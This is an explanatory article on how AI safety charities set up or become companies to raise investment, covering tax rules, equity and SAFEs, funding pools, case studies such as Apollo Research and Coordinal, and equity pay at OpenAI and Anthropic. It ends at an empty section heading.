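# How AI safety nonprofits create or become companies to raise capital

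## What a charity can sell, and what changes when it becomes a company

AI safety is research and policy work that aims to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm, including catastrophes. Outside the large AI companies, charities do much of this work, funded mostly by grants from foundations and wealthy individuals. To raise money from investors, several of these charities have, since 2019, set up companies, sold their products to companies or moved their staff into one. A conversion occurs when a for-profit company becomes the main organization doing work that a charity used to do, whatever the legal route. A spin-off is the creation of a separate company that takes over staff, products or intellectual property from an existing organization, and many conversions happen through one.

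Charities can earn money too, and some earn a good deal. A company can also sell pieces of itself.

### Fees, licences, reserves and loans

In US tax law, a charity is an organization exempt from income tax under section 501(c)(3) of the Internal Revenue Code. It must exist for purposes on a statutory list, which includes science and education, and its donors can usually deduct their gifts from their taxable income. In return, none of its net earnings may benefit a private shareholder or individual, according to *Exemption requirements 501(c)(3) organizations* from the IRS, the US tax authority. Lawyers call this restriction the non-distribution constraint.

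The constraint allows a charity to earn a surplus but limits who may receive it. Suppose a charity tests AI models for paying clients, takes in $1 million in a year and spends $800,000. It may keep the remaining $200,000 as a reserve, and it may pay its researchers reasonable salaries, but it may not pay dividends to its founders or donors. If a person with substantial influence over the charity receives an excessive benefit from a deal with it, the IRS may impose an excise tax on that person and on the managers who agreed to the deal.

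Whether the charity owes tax on its fees depends on how it earns them. The standard in Lawyers Alliance's *Charging Fees for Program Services* is whether the activity itself "contributes importantly" to the mission. For an AI safety charity, testing a model's safety would probably meet that standard, but selling spare computing time to an advertising agency probably would not. A charity may run a limited amount of unrelated business, but it may owe tax on the income. Lawmakers introduced that tax to stop charities from competing unfairly with firms that pay tax, according to Nonprofit Law Blog's *Unrelated business income tax explained*.

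A charity can also make money from its discoveries. *Revenue generating activities of charitable organizations*, a guide from Adler & Colvin, a law firm for nonprofits, gives the example of a university that patents a medical device, licenses it to manufacturers and collects a royalty on every unit. According to the guide, an organization does not qualify as a scientific charity if it keeps control of more than an insubstantial portion of the patents, copyrights and processes from its research and does not offer them to the public on a nondiscriminatory basis. It may grant one party an exclusive licence only if there is no other practicable way to bring the invention into public use. A safety charity could therefore license a monitoring tool to anyone for a fee, but it has less freedom than a company to keep the code to itself for a competitive advantage. Adler & Colvin also find the tests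 hard to satisfy for paid consulting. When commercial activity becomes too large a share of a charity's activities, the usual remedy is to move it into a separate subsidiary.

Charities can also borrow. Miller (2008), in *The Equity Capital Gap*, cites research by Robert Yetman, a management professor, which found that nonprofits borrow in about the same proportion as for-profit companies. Miller, who ran a lender to nonprofits called the Nonprofit Finance Fund, thought debt was useful when backed by a building or a signed contract, but of little use for expanding an operation with thin profits or none. A research group with no sales has nothing to repay a bank with.

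Nobody owns a 501(c)(3) charity, so it has no shares to sell to investors or give to staff. A donor who pays for the first year of a laboratory that later becomes very valuable gets a tax deduction but no share of that value.

### Equity and how investors buy it

Equity is an ownership share in a company, and its value rises and falls with the company's. Miller describes it as combining a stake in the company, a claim on distributed profits and the ability to sell the stake. If three researchers found a company and issue 8 million shares to themselves, they own all of its equity, which may be worth almost nothing on the first day.

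In a venture round, a young company sells newly created shares to investors who accept a high risk of losing their whole investment for a chance at a very large gain. If investors buy 2 million new shares from the three researchers' company at $1 each, the company receives $2 million and the investors own 2 million of 10 million shares, or 20%. At that price, the company's valuation is $10 million. Companies usually raise a "seed" round first, then Series A, B and so on. Goodfire, which builds tools for inspecting the inner workings of AI models, raised $7 million in a seed round in August 2024 (Deng, 2024, *Goodfire raises $7M seed*) and $50 million in a Series A eight months later.

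Dilution happens when a company issues new shares to others, which reduces an existing owner's percentage. The researchers in the example went from 100% to 80%. If the company later sold another 2.5 million shares at $4 each, the researchers would own 64% and the first investors 16%. The first investors' shares, which cost $2 million, would then be worth $8 million. Startups call a grant "non-dilutive" because the giver takes no shares. Seldon Lab, an accelerator (a short training and support program for new companies), works with AI safety startups. On the funding site Manifund, it described $53,000 from a philanthropic fund as non-dilutive and listed it separately from its private investors' money.

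A shareholder's voting power normally shrinks with its percentage of the shares, but a company can separate the two. The charity at the top of OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, held 26% of the operating company's shares after a restructuring in October 2025, but it still appoints every director, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*.

Very young companies often put off setting a share price by using a SAFE, a simple agreement for future equity. The investor pays now and receives shares at a later funding round. A SAFE carries no interest and has no repayment date. If an investor pays $500,000 on a SAFE that values the company at no more than $5 million, the investor gets at least a tenth of the company just before the next round. If the new investors in that round take 20%, they dilute a tenth to 8%.

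### Public benefit corporations and fiscal sponsors

Most of the AI safety organizations that have taken investment chose to be public benefit corporations (PBCs), which are for-profit companies whose directors must balance shareholders' returns with a stated public benefit. A PBC formed to make AI agents safer could turn away a lucrative customer whose plans would defeat that purpose. Unlike a charity, it could also pay its investors a dividend. "At its heart, a PBC is still a for-profit corporation," University of Texas law professor Dammann said in Engadget's *Why OpenAI is trying to untangle its 'bespoke' corporate structure*. Dammann and other scholars Engadget interviewed thought the directors' legal duty was weak, so a lot depends on what each company writes into its own documents. PBCs are easily confused with California's "nonprofit public benefit corporations," which are ordinary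 charities.

A fiscal sponsor is an existing charity that legally houses a project and receives donations on its behalf. This lets a new research group start work without waiting for the IRS to recognize its own charity. If a foundation gives $100,000 for the group, the sponsor might keep $7,000 for administration and pay the researchers' salaries from the rest. But because the project is legally part of the sponsor, the sponsor usually owns what the project's staff make, and a company that later wants those assets has to acquire them from the sponsor.

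### Four routes to investment

A charity can create a company, sell stakes in it to investors, and keep control of it while remaining a charity. OpenAI (2019) did this with OpenAI LP, a partnership controlled by the nonprofit's board. The partnership capped what investors could earn, at 100 times their money for the first round, and anything above the cap was to go to the nonprofit. US law leaves most charities free to do this, but strict rules apply to private foundations, which typically depend on one donor or a small group. *The Anatomy of Nonprofit Control of Business Enterprise* (Eldar and Ørberg) explains that a foundation holding more than 20% of a business must sell the excess in time or face a tax of up to 200%, with a few exceptions. The paper also distinguishes two motives for controlling a business. The charity behind Newman's Own, a food company, owns the business for the income,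 while OpenAI's nonprofit had control so that the business itself would serve the mission. An AI safety charity with a subsidiary would ordinarily have the second motive.

A charity can instead sell its assets to an independent company. It gives up control of the work in exchange for cash, shares or both. In 2023, the research charity Ought sold the intellectual property of Elicit, a research assistant built on language models, to a new public benefit corporation, also called Elicit. Most of Ought's staff moved to the new company. Ought kept an equity stake, and its board wrote that the charity might resume activities if Elicit returned profits to its investors.

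A project inside a fiscal sponsor raises investment by moving out of the sponsor into a new company. Apollo Research (2026), which tests advanced AI models for deceptive behavior, announced such a move in January 2026. The new PBC bought the intellectual property from the nonprofit at a price set by an outside valuation firm. Luthien, which was developing safety tools for AI coding agents, made a similar move soon afterwards, but it left a small, new nonprofit of its own rather than a sponsor. That nonprofit had listed about $187,000 in donations over twelve months on Manifund, $150,000 of it from a single seed grant, and the IRS had not yet ruled on its charitable status. Luthien's founders had assigned their inventions directly to the PBC, so there was no intellectual property to buy back.

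Founders can also start a company instead of a charity. Conjecture, a London startup for research on alignment (the problem of making AI systems do what people intend), launched in 2022 with venture capital and without a settled product. Its founders argued in *We Are Conjecture, A New Alignment Research Startup* that a company with products could attract investment quickly, and that wide appeal would let them choose investors who supported the mission. They kept a supermajority of the voting shares and full control of the board. Goodfire, a PBC, also started as a company.

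| Organization | Year of launch or change | Route | First investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2019 | Subsidiary under the charity's control | Over $100 million, followed by $1 billion from Microsoft |
| Conjecture | 2022 | Company from the start | Venture capital from Nat Friedman, Patrick and John Collison and others; no amount in the launch announcement |
| Ought and Elicit | 2023 | Sale of assets to an independent company | $9 million |
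| Goodfire | 2024 | Company from the start | $7 million seed round under Lightspeed Venture Partners |
| Apollo Research | 2026 | Move out of a fiscal sponsor into a new company | Seed round under the venture firm 50Y; no amount in the announcement |
| Luthien | 2026 | Move out of its own nonprofit into a new company | None in the announcement; place in Seldon Lab's accelerator |

OpenAI raised money in two separate deals in 2019. Investors in the first round included Khosla Ventures and a charitable foundation of LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman. Microsoft invested later, with a profit cap that OpenAI declined to disclose, Kahn (2019) reported in *How OpenAI, Founded to Keep Powerful A.I. Out of Corporate Hands*.

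Conjecture and Goodfire were never charities. They received no charitable assets, and no charity's board had to approve their plans. They are still a useful comparison because they set out to do research of a kind that safety charities also do, and used investors' money from the start. A difficult legal transfer cannot have caused whatever happened to their research under the need for revenue. The comparison is limited because people who choose to found a company may differ from people who choose to found a charity, and nobody can observe what the same researchers would have done on grants.

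### The trade-off

A company can raise sums that few donors would give. OpenAI (2024) counted $137 million in cash donations to its nonprofit, compared with a 2019 estimate that it would need about $10 billion. Product sales may also keep funding research after a foundation changes its priorities, and Apollo Research expected that a nonprofit would struggle to meet the growing demand for its work at scale. But investors expect a return, which creates a risk of mission drift, where an organization gradually moves away from its founding purpose. Customers pay for what helps them now, so staff and attention may shift from research that has no buyer to research that sells. Formal control may not prevent this. Eldar and Ørberg argue that a minority investor can steer a company that a charity controls, because the company depends on that investor for capital. A conversion can also conflict with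 charity law, since a charity's money and inventions must continue to serve charitable purposes even when the people who produced them have left for a company. Some organizations try to combine both kinds of funding. Apollo Research, for example, still accepts philanthropic support for its governance work and part of its research, while investors fund the product.

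## What venture investors offer that grants do not

Investors put far more money into AI than donors put into AI safety, but only a small share of it reaches companies that sell AI safety products or services. On a narrow count, those companies raised about as much in 2025 as donors gave to AI safety.

### The size of the two pools

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists estimates of what thirteen philanthropic funders gave in 2025 and expect to give in 2026. The estimates add up to about $566 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026. Both totals are rough because they count some money twice when funders give to one another. The 2026 total also includes $1 billion that the largest funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), has allocated to catastrophic risks of every kind.

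AI companies raised $102 billion of the $159 billion that startups raised in the third quarter of 2026, according to Crunchbase data in International Business Times' *AI is Taking Almost Two Thirds of All Venture Funding* (2026). KPMG put the quarter's total at $170.9 billion, according to Financial News' *AI megadeals drive venture capital to $170.9bn in third quarter* (2026). Much of this money is not available to small research groups. In Crunchbase's data, 27 companies that raised $1 billion or more took about a third of the quarter's funding, including Safe Superintelligence, which raised $5 billion to build advanced AI. The number of venture deals has also fallen by 23%, according to Dominguez's *Global Venture Funding Hit $698B Through Q3 as Deal Count Fell 23%* (2026).

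Safety startups raised much less. *All the fundraising deals in the AI safety market*, by the market research firm New Market Pitch, lists 33 deals worth $817 million between January 2025 and March 2026. The list covers products that measure, limit or govern the behavior of AI models, but not general cybersecurity. Most of the listed companies sell security to large businesses, for example by finding chatbots that employees use without permission. Catastrophic risk hardly appears in the descriptions. The 2025 deals total $544 million, but the firm's *What are the fundraising trends in the AI safety market?* gives $626 million for that year, and the deal list omits Goodfire. Software Strategies Blog, whose much wider count includes network security, found that AI security startups raised $6.34 billion in 2025, nearly triple the 2024 figure.

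The gap between funding for AI development and for AI safety depends heavily on what counts as safety. Apart Research's older essay *AI safety needs to scale, and here's how you can do it* contrasted $67 billion of yearly investment in AI development with $250 million for AI safety. A reader objected that the $67 billion must include a lot of work on reliability, monitoring and security, and the author agreed.

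One reason a safety group might want more money than donors usually give is to buy computing power. In *The case for AGI safety products*, Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, expected that it would be possible to spend $10 million to $100 million on compute for automated safety work in 2026 or 2027. He had in mind systems that design and run their own tests of AI models, monitor AI agents or search for attacks that work on them, and that keep improving as they get more compute. These systems still needed too much human help when he wrote, so the figure is a forecast, and he was raising money for this kind of work as a founder.

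Very few donors could give a group $50 million for compute. Coefficient is one of them. It gave one organization, Resolution, $160 million in 2026, and Project Tailwind, its call for new AI safety organizations, offers $20 million to $200 million or more at the largest stage. But only three funders on Manifund's list expect to give more than $100 million in total this year.

### How many funders, and how fast

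Grant funding is also concentrated among a few donors. Coefficient accounts for 72% of the 2025 total and 54% of the 2026 total. Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, and Moskovitz also paid for $29 million of the $63 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in its 2026 main round. If one of these funders rejects an applicant, the next funder may depend on the same donor. Venture deals are spread among more investors. Lightspeed Venture Partners, the most active investor in New Market Pitch's list, took part in five of the 33 deals, and no other named investor took part in more than three.

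Grants can be quick, but usually only small ones. Manifund gives these times:

| Grant program | Size of grant | Time to a decision |
|---|---|---|
| BlueDot Impact, Rapid Grants | Up to $20,000 | 5 days on average |
| Manifund, Falcon Fund | Mostly $25,000 to $150,000 | About a week |
| BlueDot Impact, Seed Grants | $20,000 to $200,000 | About 4 weeks |
| Transformative AI Fund | Typically $10,000 to $150,000 | 6 to 8 weeks, currently longer |
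| Survival and Flourishing Fund, main round of 2026 | About $550,000 on average | Just over 5 months after applications closed |

Venture investors have no application calendar, so founders can approach twenty of them in the same week, and interest from one tends to hurry the others. A company that no investor is eager to fund may still spend months in meetings. Investors have recently been eager to fund AI startups, which exceeded the market medians for both round size and valuation at the seed and Series A stages in the first quarter of 2026, according to Fenwick's *AI as the Center of Gravity for VC* (2026).

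### A venture round, step by step

The three researchers who want to sell 20% of their company for $2 million start by pitching to investors. They describe the product, who will buy it and how the company could become many times more valuable. Investors care about that growth because their few successes have to pay for the many failures. A grant application for the same work would explain why the research matters and could leave out the market.

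An investor who agrees to invest signs a term sheet, a short and mostly non-binding summary of the price of the shares and the rights that come with them. Lawyers then check the company and write the final contracts, in which the company promises, among other things, that it has disclosed any lawsuits and owns its inventions. A team that has just left a charity or a fiscal sponsor may find the promise about ownership hard to make.

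Investors normally receive preferred shares, which differ from the founders' common shares mainly in being paid first when the company is sold. If investors put in $2 million for a 20% stake and the company later sells for $5 million, their share of the price would be $1 million, but a standard preference lets them take back their $2 million first. The common shareholders split the remaining $3 million. If the company sells for $50 million, the investors do better by converting to common shares and taking 20%, or $10 million.

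The lead investor often gets a seat on the board as well. Larger investors usually get information rights, which entitle them to regular accounts and budgets, and a veto over a few decisions such as selling the company. A SAFE holder normally gets none of these rights until the SAFE converts. *SAFEx* (2021), from the law firm Wilson Sonsini, then gives the holder at least as many preferred shares as the same money would buy at the new price.

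Founders commonly plan for a seed round to last 18 to 24 months. A company that raises $2 million and spends $100,000 a month has enough for 20 months. Since raising the next round may take half a year, the researchers have about 14 months to produce something that will persuade new investors. Most companies need paying customers and growing revenue by then, although a research-heavy company may be able to raise money with a striking technical result and a believable product. Apart Research suggested $1 million in annual recurring revenue as a sign that a product meets a real demand, and warned founders against expanding before they reached it. It also advised taking investment late, to limit dilution and keep control.

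Grants also run out, but a donor may renew one at the same size for the same kind of work. A venture investor will probably consider a company a disappointment if its revenue hasn't grown after two years.

### Whether investors' money lasts longer

The best argument for investors is what happened to grantees of the FTX Future Fund, the charitable fund of a cryptocurrency exchange. The fund launched in February 2022 with plans to give away at least $100 million in its first year, and AI safety was among its priorities. FTX collapsed that November. The fund's whole staff resigned and warned that it would probably be unable to honor many of its grants, so groups that had hired people because they were promised grants lost the money. FTX's bankruptcy estate later sought to recover some of the grants already paid.

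FTX had also bought about $500 million of shares in Anthropic, the AI company that develops Claude. FTX's bankruptcy estate sold those shares to other investors, and Anthropic kept the money FTX had paid. Bankruptcy courts can recover a gift more easily than a payment for shares, because the recipient of a gift gave nothing of equal value in return.

Other donors have pulled back without any fraud or bankruptcy. The Long-Term Future Fund gave $5 million to $6 million a year through 2024, but Manifund found only $1.2 million in grants in the fund's public records for 2025. The fund closed in August 2026. In October 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund withdrew a grant recommendation three days after announcing it, because of the recipient's public statements. A company with several investors is less exposed to one funder's decision to withdraw.

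Venture capital is more exposed to the market than grants are. On November 5, 2026, the Nasdaq Composite, a US share index with many technology companies, fell 5.5%, to about 12% below its October record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). Investors worried about AI's financing and returns, according to Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026). Startups do not trade on the Nasdaq, so a fall in share prices affects them later, when investors decide what to pay in their next round. Venture funding was already falling, though from a very high level, with Crunchbase's third-quarter total 25% below the second quarter's.

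A low share price reduces the founders' control because they must issue more shares to raise the same amount. After their first round, the three researchers hold 8 million of 10 million shares. Suppose they need another $2 million. At $4 a share they would issue 500,000 new shares and keep 76% of the company, but at 50 cents they would issue 4 million and keep 57%. If the market is bad enough, nobody will buy shares at any price, and even a company with a sound product may close.

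Grants also depend partly on the stock market, because much of donors' wealth is in technology shares. The OpenAI Foundation, which Manifund expects to give $250 million in 2026, owes its wealth to its stake in OpenAI. A long slump in AI shares would probably reduce both grants and venture investment. Taking investment does make a safety group less dependent on the judgment of one or two grantmakers, which matters when one funder supplies more than half of the money. It is harder to argue that venture funding is more durable than grants. A company can do without both only if its revenue covers its costs, which is seldom the case at the seed stage.

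### Investors and programs for safety startups

Several funds invest specifically in AI safety. Those that pay for equity require a company in practice.

Juniper Ventures, an early-stage firm in San Francisco, invests only in "AI assurance," meaning technology that makes AI systems secure and trustworthy. MATS, a training program for safety researchers, says on its *Juniper Ventures* page that the category ranges from interpretability and model testing to energy and computer hardware. DNV, a Norwegian company that certifies ships and industrial equipment, committed $2.5 million to Juniper's second fund, and Apollo Research was among that fund's first three investments.

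The smaller Safe AI Fund (SAIF) invests $100,000 on a SAFE with a $10 million cap, according to the listing *Safe Artificial Intelligence Fund*, so it gets at least 1% of the company just before the next round. In *Accelerating Safely*, its founder Geoff Ralston, a former president of the startup accelerator Y Combinator, promised weekly office hours and help finding customers and raising a seed round.

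Fifty Years (50Y), the venture firm that led Apollo's seed round, also trains founders. Fifty Years says the AI track of its 5050 program teaches scientists over 13 weeks how to turn research into a startup. The program charges no fee and takes no equity, but its purpose is to produce companies, and Fifty Years reports in *Build an Aligned AI Future* that 5050 has helped launch 78. Entrepreneur First (EF), a London-based investor in people who do not yet have a company, ran a group on "def/acc," or defensive acceleration, which means building technology to protect against major threats. In *Introducing def/acc at EF*, Clifford (2024) called def/acc an especially good way to think about AI. EF says it covers founders' living costs during its programs with a grant they do not repay.

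Seldon Lab, the accelerator that took in Luthien, invests up to $500,000, according to *Request For Startups, AI Security*. Seldon Lab announced that the six teams in its second batch presented their work to investors in April 2026. On Manifund, Seldon reported that companies in its first batch had together raised more than $10 million and signed contracts with Anthropic and xAI. When another user asked how much of this would have happened anyway, co-founder Esben Kran took credit for at least $565,000 of the investment, by his own estimate, and for helping companies become PBCs and blocking a "predatory investor." Seldon also listed drift away from safety-critical problems among the program's most likely causes of failure.

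Founders who have not settled on a legal form can seek support from organizations that back both nonprofits and companies, and becoming a company at that stage does not necessarily bring in much more money. According to Manifund, Halcyon Futures offers nonprofits seed grants of up to $3 million and companies investments of up to $5 million, sometimes much more. Macroscopic Ventures, a Swiss nonprofit, also makes grants and invests in companies, although it does not reply to most proposals. Catalyze Impact ran an incubation program for nonprofit and for-profit founders in London in the winter of 2024/25, and eleven organizations took part.

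### Coordinal: $125,000 and no second round

Coordinal Research ran out of money despite going through two of these programs. Its founder left a machine learning job in late 2024 to build a platform for automated safety research. A researcher would type a request such as "repeat this experiment with one change," and the system would set up the computers, write the code, run the experiment and return a report. Catalyze Impact's program helped the founder look for partners, and the two co-founders began working together in early 2025.

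Coordinal spent much of the next six months applying for grants from ARIA (a British government research agency), Open Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Foresight Institute, and won none. Meanwhile, the founder paid for computing out of savings. In April 2025, an investor who had earlier turned Coordinal down agreed to invest after a new introduction and an email that took three hours to write. The investor put in $125,000 on a "most favored nation" SAFE, which entitles the holder to any better terms the company gives later SAFE investors.

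The two still could not decide between a charity and a company. Eventually the founder, frustrated by slow grantmakers, spent a day registering a Delaware corporation. The $125,000 felt like a lot, but more than half went to computing and contractors, and the rest would have covered two San Francisco Bay Area salaries for at most six months.

In September 2025 the co-founders joined 50Y's 5050 program and worked on a product for overseeing AI agents. During the program, the founder concluded that a safety startup had to give up much of its safety vision to attract strong venture funding, and that investors mostly wanted security software that sits between AI models and a business's own systems. The co-founders split up in October. The founder started again with a second partner in November, but that partner left in late January 2026. Both splits took time and legal work.

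The last attempt went well technically. The system's average score on RE-Bench, a set of seven AI research tasks, rose from 0.547 to 1.624 in a month, for about $30,000 of computing. But a friend who tried the app in February could not work out how to use it. Coordinal asked Coefficient Giving for $1 million to run for a year with three engineers or researchers on staff. Coefficient declined in April, citing too little research experience. By then Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, had several of the features that Coordinal had built.

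The founder blamed the funding system only in part. One person had tried to do three jobs, had shown the work to almost nobody and had waited too long to produce results that a funder could judge. Donors and investors had also turned out to have narrow interests, with donors wanting research credentials and investors wanting a security product. The founder came to think that a small sum can do harm by keeping a team going without paying for the actual work. Coordinal is now dormant, but the SAFE is still in force, and its terms will apply if the company starts up again.

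## Equity pay as a reason to become a company

A company can also pay staff partly in shares, which helps it hire people whose full market salary it can't afford. AI safety charities compete with AI companies for engineers and researchers, but they have to pay mostly in cash.

### Options and vesting

Young companies usually give staff options instead of shares. An option is the right to buy a share at a fixed price, normally the share's value on the day of the grant. If an engineer has options on 50,000 shares at 30 cents and the shares rise to $5, the engineer can pay $15,000 for stock worth $250,000. If the shares fall to 10 cents, the engineer can leave the options unused and lose only the salary given up for them.

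Employees earn their options over time, which is called vesting. On a common four-year schedule, a quarter of the options vest at the end of the first year, and the rest vest in equal monthly portions over the next three years. An engineer who leaves after two years keeps half. Many companies then allow about three months to buy the shares, so the engineer may have to pay for them, and sometimes pay tax on the gain, long before anyone will buy the stock.

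Shares in a private company are hard to sell. Staff usually wait until the company is acquired, lists on a stock exchange, or arranges a tender offer, in which investors buy shares from staff at a set price. The company can decide who takes part. A sale that OpenAI planned in 2025 was open to current and former employees who had worked there for at least two years, according to Fortune (2025).

### What a charity can offer instead

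A charity has no shares to give, but it can offer more cash. US tax rules require a charity's pay to be reasonable compared with what similar organizations pay for similar work, and these may include ordinary companies. A board that wants to pay an engineer $350,000 would collect salary data for comparable jobs, have directors with no personal interest in the decision approve the figure, and record its reasons. A small safety charity's budget will probably limit pay more than the law does.

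A charity may also pay bonuses, such as one for finishing a set of model tests on time, if total pay stays reasonable. A bonus set as a percentage of the charity's surplus is riskier because it looks like a share of profit.

A company owned by a charity can grant its staff options on its own shares. If a staff member also has substantial influence over the charity, pay from both organizations counts toward the limit on that person's pay. OpenAI used a version of this approach in 2019, when most of its staff moved to its new partnership, which had around 100 employees.

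### Two offers to one engineer

Suppose a charity offers an engineer $250,000 a year, and a startup offers $180,000 plus options to buy 50,000 of its 10 million shares (0.5%) at 30 cents each. By choosing the startup, the engineer would give up $280,000 in salary over four years. The figures here ignore tax.

| Outcome after four years | Value of one share | Gain on the options | Total compared with the charity's offer |
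|---|---|---|---|
| The startup fails | $0 | $0 | $280,000 less |
| A buyer pays $30 million | $2 | $85,000 | $195,000 less |
| A buyer pays $1 billion | $50 | $2,485,000 | $2,205,000 more |

In the $30 million sale, the startup had already raised $10 million by selling 2.5 million new shares, which diluted the engineer's stake from 0.5% to 0.4%. Those investors take their $10 million back first, because their 20% stake would bring only $6 million. That leaves $20 million, or $2 for each of the other 10 million shares. In the $1 billion sale, further funding rounds had raised the total to 20 million shares and cut the engineer's stake to 0.25%.

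If the chances of the three outcomes are 80%, 15% and 5%, the options are worth about $137,000 on average, less than half of the lost salary. The chance of the $1 billion sale would have to be about 11% for the two offers to be worth the same on average. The startup's offer appeals mainly to people who are more optimistic about the company than that, or who like a small chance of a very large gain. The startup saves $700,000 a year in cash on ten such hires.

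Large AI companies don't ask candidates to accept less cash. In 2023, the investment research firm Sacra estimated in *OpenAI governance by force* that OpenAI's technical staff made at least $925,000 a year, roughly $305,000 in cash and $620,000 in equity. The cash alone was more than the charity in the example pays. A well-funded charity might match that. A new safety startup could also offer equity, but its shares would be much harder to value or sell than OpenAI's.

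### What organizations have said about equity

When OpenAI announced its capped-profit company in 2019, it gave staff pay as one of its reasons. It said it would need billions of dollars for computing and for "attracting and retaining talented people," and that capped returns would let it raise capital and "attract employees with startup-like equity." When it restructured in October 2025, OpenAI similarly said the new structure would help it raise money and attract and keep talent.

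Apollo Research and Conjecture gave other reasons for being companies: growing demand in Apollo's case, and quick access to investors in Conjecture's.

Lysander Mawby and Josh Landes make the general case for equity in an essay for BlueDot Impact, which trains people to work on AI safety. They call equity for early employees "extremely useful for attracting top technical talent" and "entirely unavailable to non-profits." A charity with a subsidiary can partly get around this. They also think many talented people find a growing company with many users more gratifying than publishing research reports. Mawby was building an AI safety company himself, and the essay includes no hiring data.

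Equity can also attract altruistic staff because they can give it away. OpenAI used the chance to donate equity to charity to recruit staff, a source told The Verge, but allowed these donations about 18 months late.

### The staff letter of November 2023

Employees who hold equity gain when their company grows, so they may resist a decision that protects the mission but lowers the share price. OpenAI anticipated this conflict in 2019, when all its employees signed an agreement that the company's duty to its Charter, a statement of its mission, came first, even if they lost some or all of their financial stake.

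On November 17, 2023, the board of OpenAI's nonprofit fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. The venture firm Thrive Capital was then offering to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, in a tender offer due to end in early December. Employees had not yet received the money, and Shontell (2023) wrote in *The OpenAI saga is far from over* that the deal was "as good as dead" without Altman. By the end of November 20, 747 of 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to quit and join Microsoft unless the remaining directors resigned and reinstated him, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Shontell understood that one of the venture firms had helped draft the letter.

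Thrive meanwhile went ahead with its offer, assuming it could get Altman back, according to South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits*. Altman returned within days, and most of the directors who had fired him left the board. The share sale went through at the $86 billion valuation by February 2024, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Deal Lets Employees Sell Shares at $86 Billion Valuation* (2024).

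Money was probably one motive among several. Helen Toner, one of the directors who had voted to fire Altman, said in The TED AI Show's *What really went down at OpenAI and the future of regulation* (2024) that staff heard early on that either Altman would return with a new board or the company would be destroyed. She said some were about to make a lot of money from the tender offer, others loved their team, feared losing their job or cared about the work, and some were afraid that Altman would retaliate if they opposed him. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* offers a simpler explanation, that the great majority preferred to work at a more traditional startup. Staff might also have lost a lot by joining Microsoft, since Shontell counted them among the likely losers if Altman stayed there.

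Because 97% of staff signed, nobody can separate these motives from the list of signatories. But the episode does show a weakness in the 2019 agreement, which set out what the company owed its staff if the mission and their stakes came into conflict but could not stop them from leaving together. Employees of an ordinary charity could also threaten to leave, but they would have no share sale to protect.

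### Vested equity and silence

Equity can also discourage people from criticizing a company after they leave. In May 2024, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI's exit agreement forbade former employees from ever criticizing the company or acknowledging that the agreement existed (quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*). Those who refused to sign risked losing their vested equity, which was pay they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI governance researcher at OpenAI, left without signing. He estimated that the equity at risk was at least 85% of his family's net worth.

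Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. He said he had not known about the provision and was embarrassed by it. Gizmodo reported that documents leaked to Vox suggested that he had known, because he and other senior executives had signed papers containing the terms.

Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reports that OpenAI then wrote to its former employees that it had not canceled and would not cancel any vested units, whether or not they had signed its exit papers. It released them from the promise not to criticize the company, except where the promise was mutual, and said it would remove that promise from the papers.

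These changes removed the explicit threat. But former employees who still hold shares have a reason to keep quiet even without a contract, because criticism that harms the company also lowers the value of their shares. Ho, a former OpenAI researcher who had just started a company, told Fortune (2026) that he was "stressing about what's going to happen" to his vested equity, which he could not yet sell and which made up a huge proportion of his net worth. He suspected that most of his former colleagues didn't dwell on theirs.

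Some former staff do speak out, including a group that publicly asked California's attorney general in April 2025 to act against OpenAI's for-profit plan (Goldman, 2025, *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG*). A charity can also offer severance pay in exchange for silence, but its former staff have no shares to lose.

### Donations from staff equity

Mawby and Landes answer worries about profit by arguing that founders and early employees of a successful company gain money and influence, which they can put back into safety by starting or funding other organizations. For example, Coefficient Giving's main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, made his fortune by co-founding Facebook, which had nothing to do with AI safety at the time. He was also an early investor in Anthropic (Pollard, 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*).

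Anthropic's staff may soon give on a similar scale. The company listed its shares in November 2026 at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. Canelakes (2026) wrote in *'Voluntary, revocable'* that about half of its employees take part in a program for donating equity. Anthropic gives three shares for each share that longer-serving employees pledge, and one for each share that newer employees pledge. Canelakes cites an estimate by the news site TechCrunch that employees have pledged about $23 billion in stock, which would bring roughly $53 billion more in matching shares at $95 each. The shares closed at $87.64 on November 23, so both sums were lower by then.

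If 5% of the employees' $23 billion went to AI safety, the field would receive $1.15 billion, about twice what the thirteen funders on Manifund's list gave in 2025. But many employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027, and donor-advised funds (charitable accounts from which donors recommend grants) have no deadline for passing money to a working charity. The seven co-founders have separately promised to give away 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the listing price, but Anthropic's filing describes these pledges as revocable and not legally binding.

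Much of the money may go to causes other than AI safety. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* expected large sums for global health and political campaigns as well as AI safety. According to the article, groups such as PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to advanced AI development, were unlikely to receive much, while groups that test models or do alignment research could receive a lot. Donors who still hold Anthropic shares would then be funding organizations that may have to judge Anthropic.

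Some of those organizations limit whose money they accept. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, told Transformer that it takes no money from AI companies, their executives, or people it works with directly on major decisions about risk. It said it was usually stricter in practice and had turned down donations to protect its impartiality. Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, does accept money from large AI developers.

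The giving so far comes from a few extremely valuable companies, and a safety startup that sells for a modest price would produce far less. The engineer in the example would give up $280,000 in salary and get $85,000 from the $30 million sale, leaving less to donate than if they had worked for the charity.

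## Program-related investments and recoverable grants

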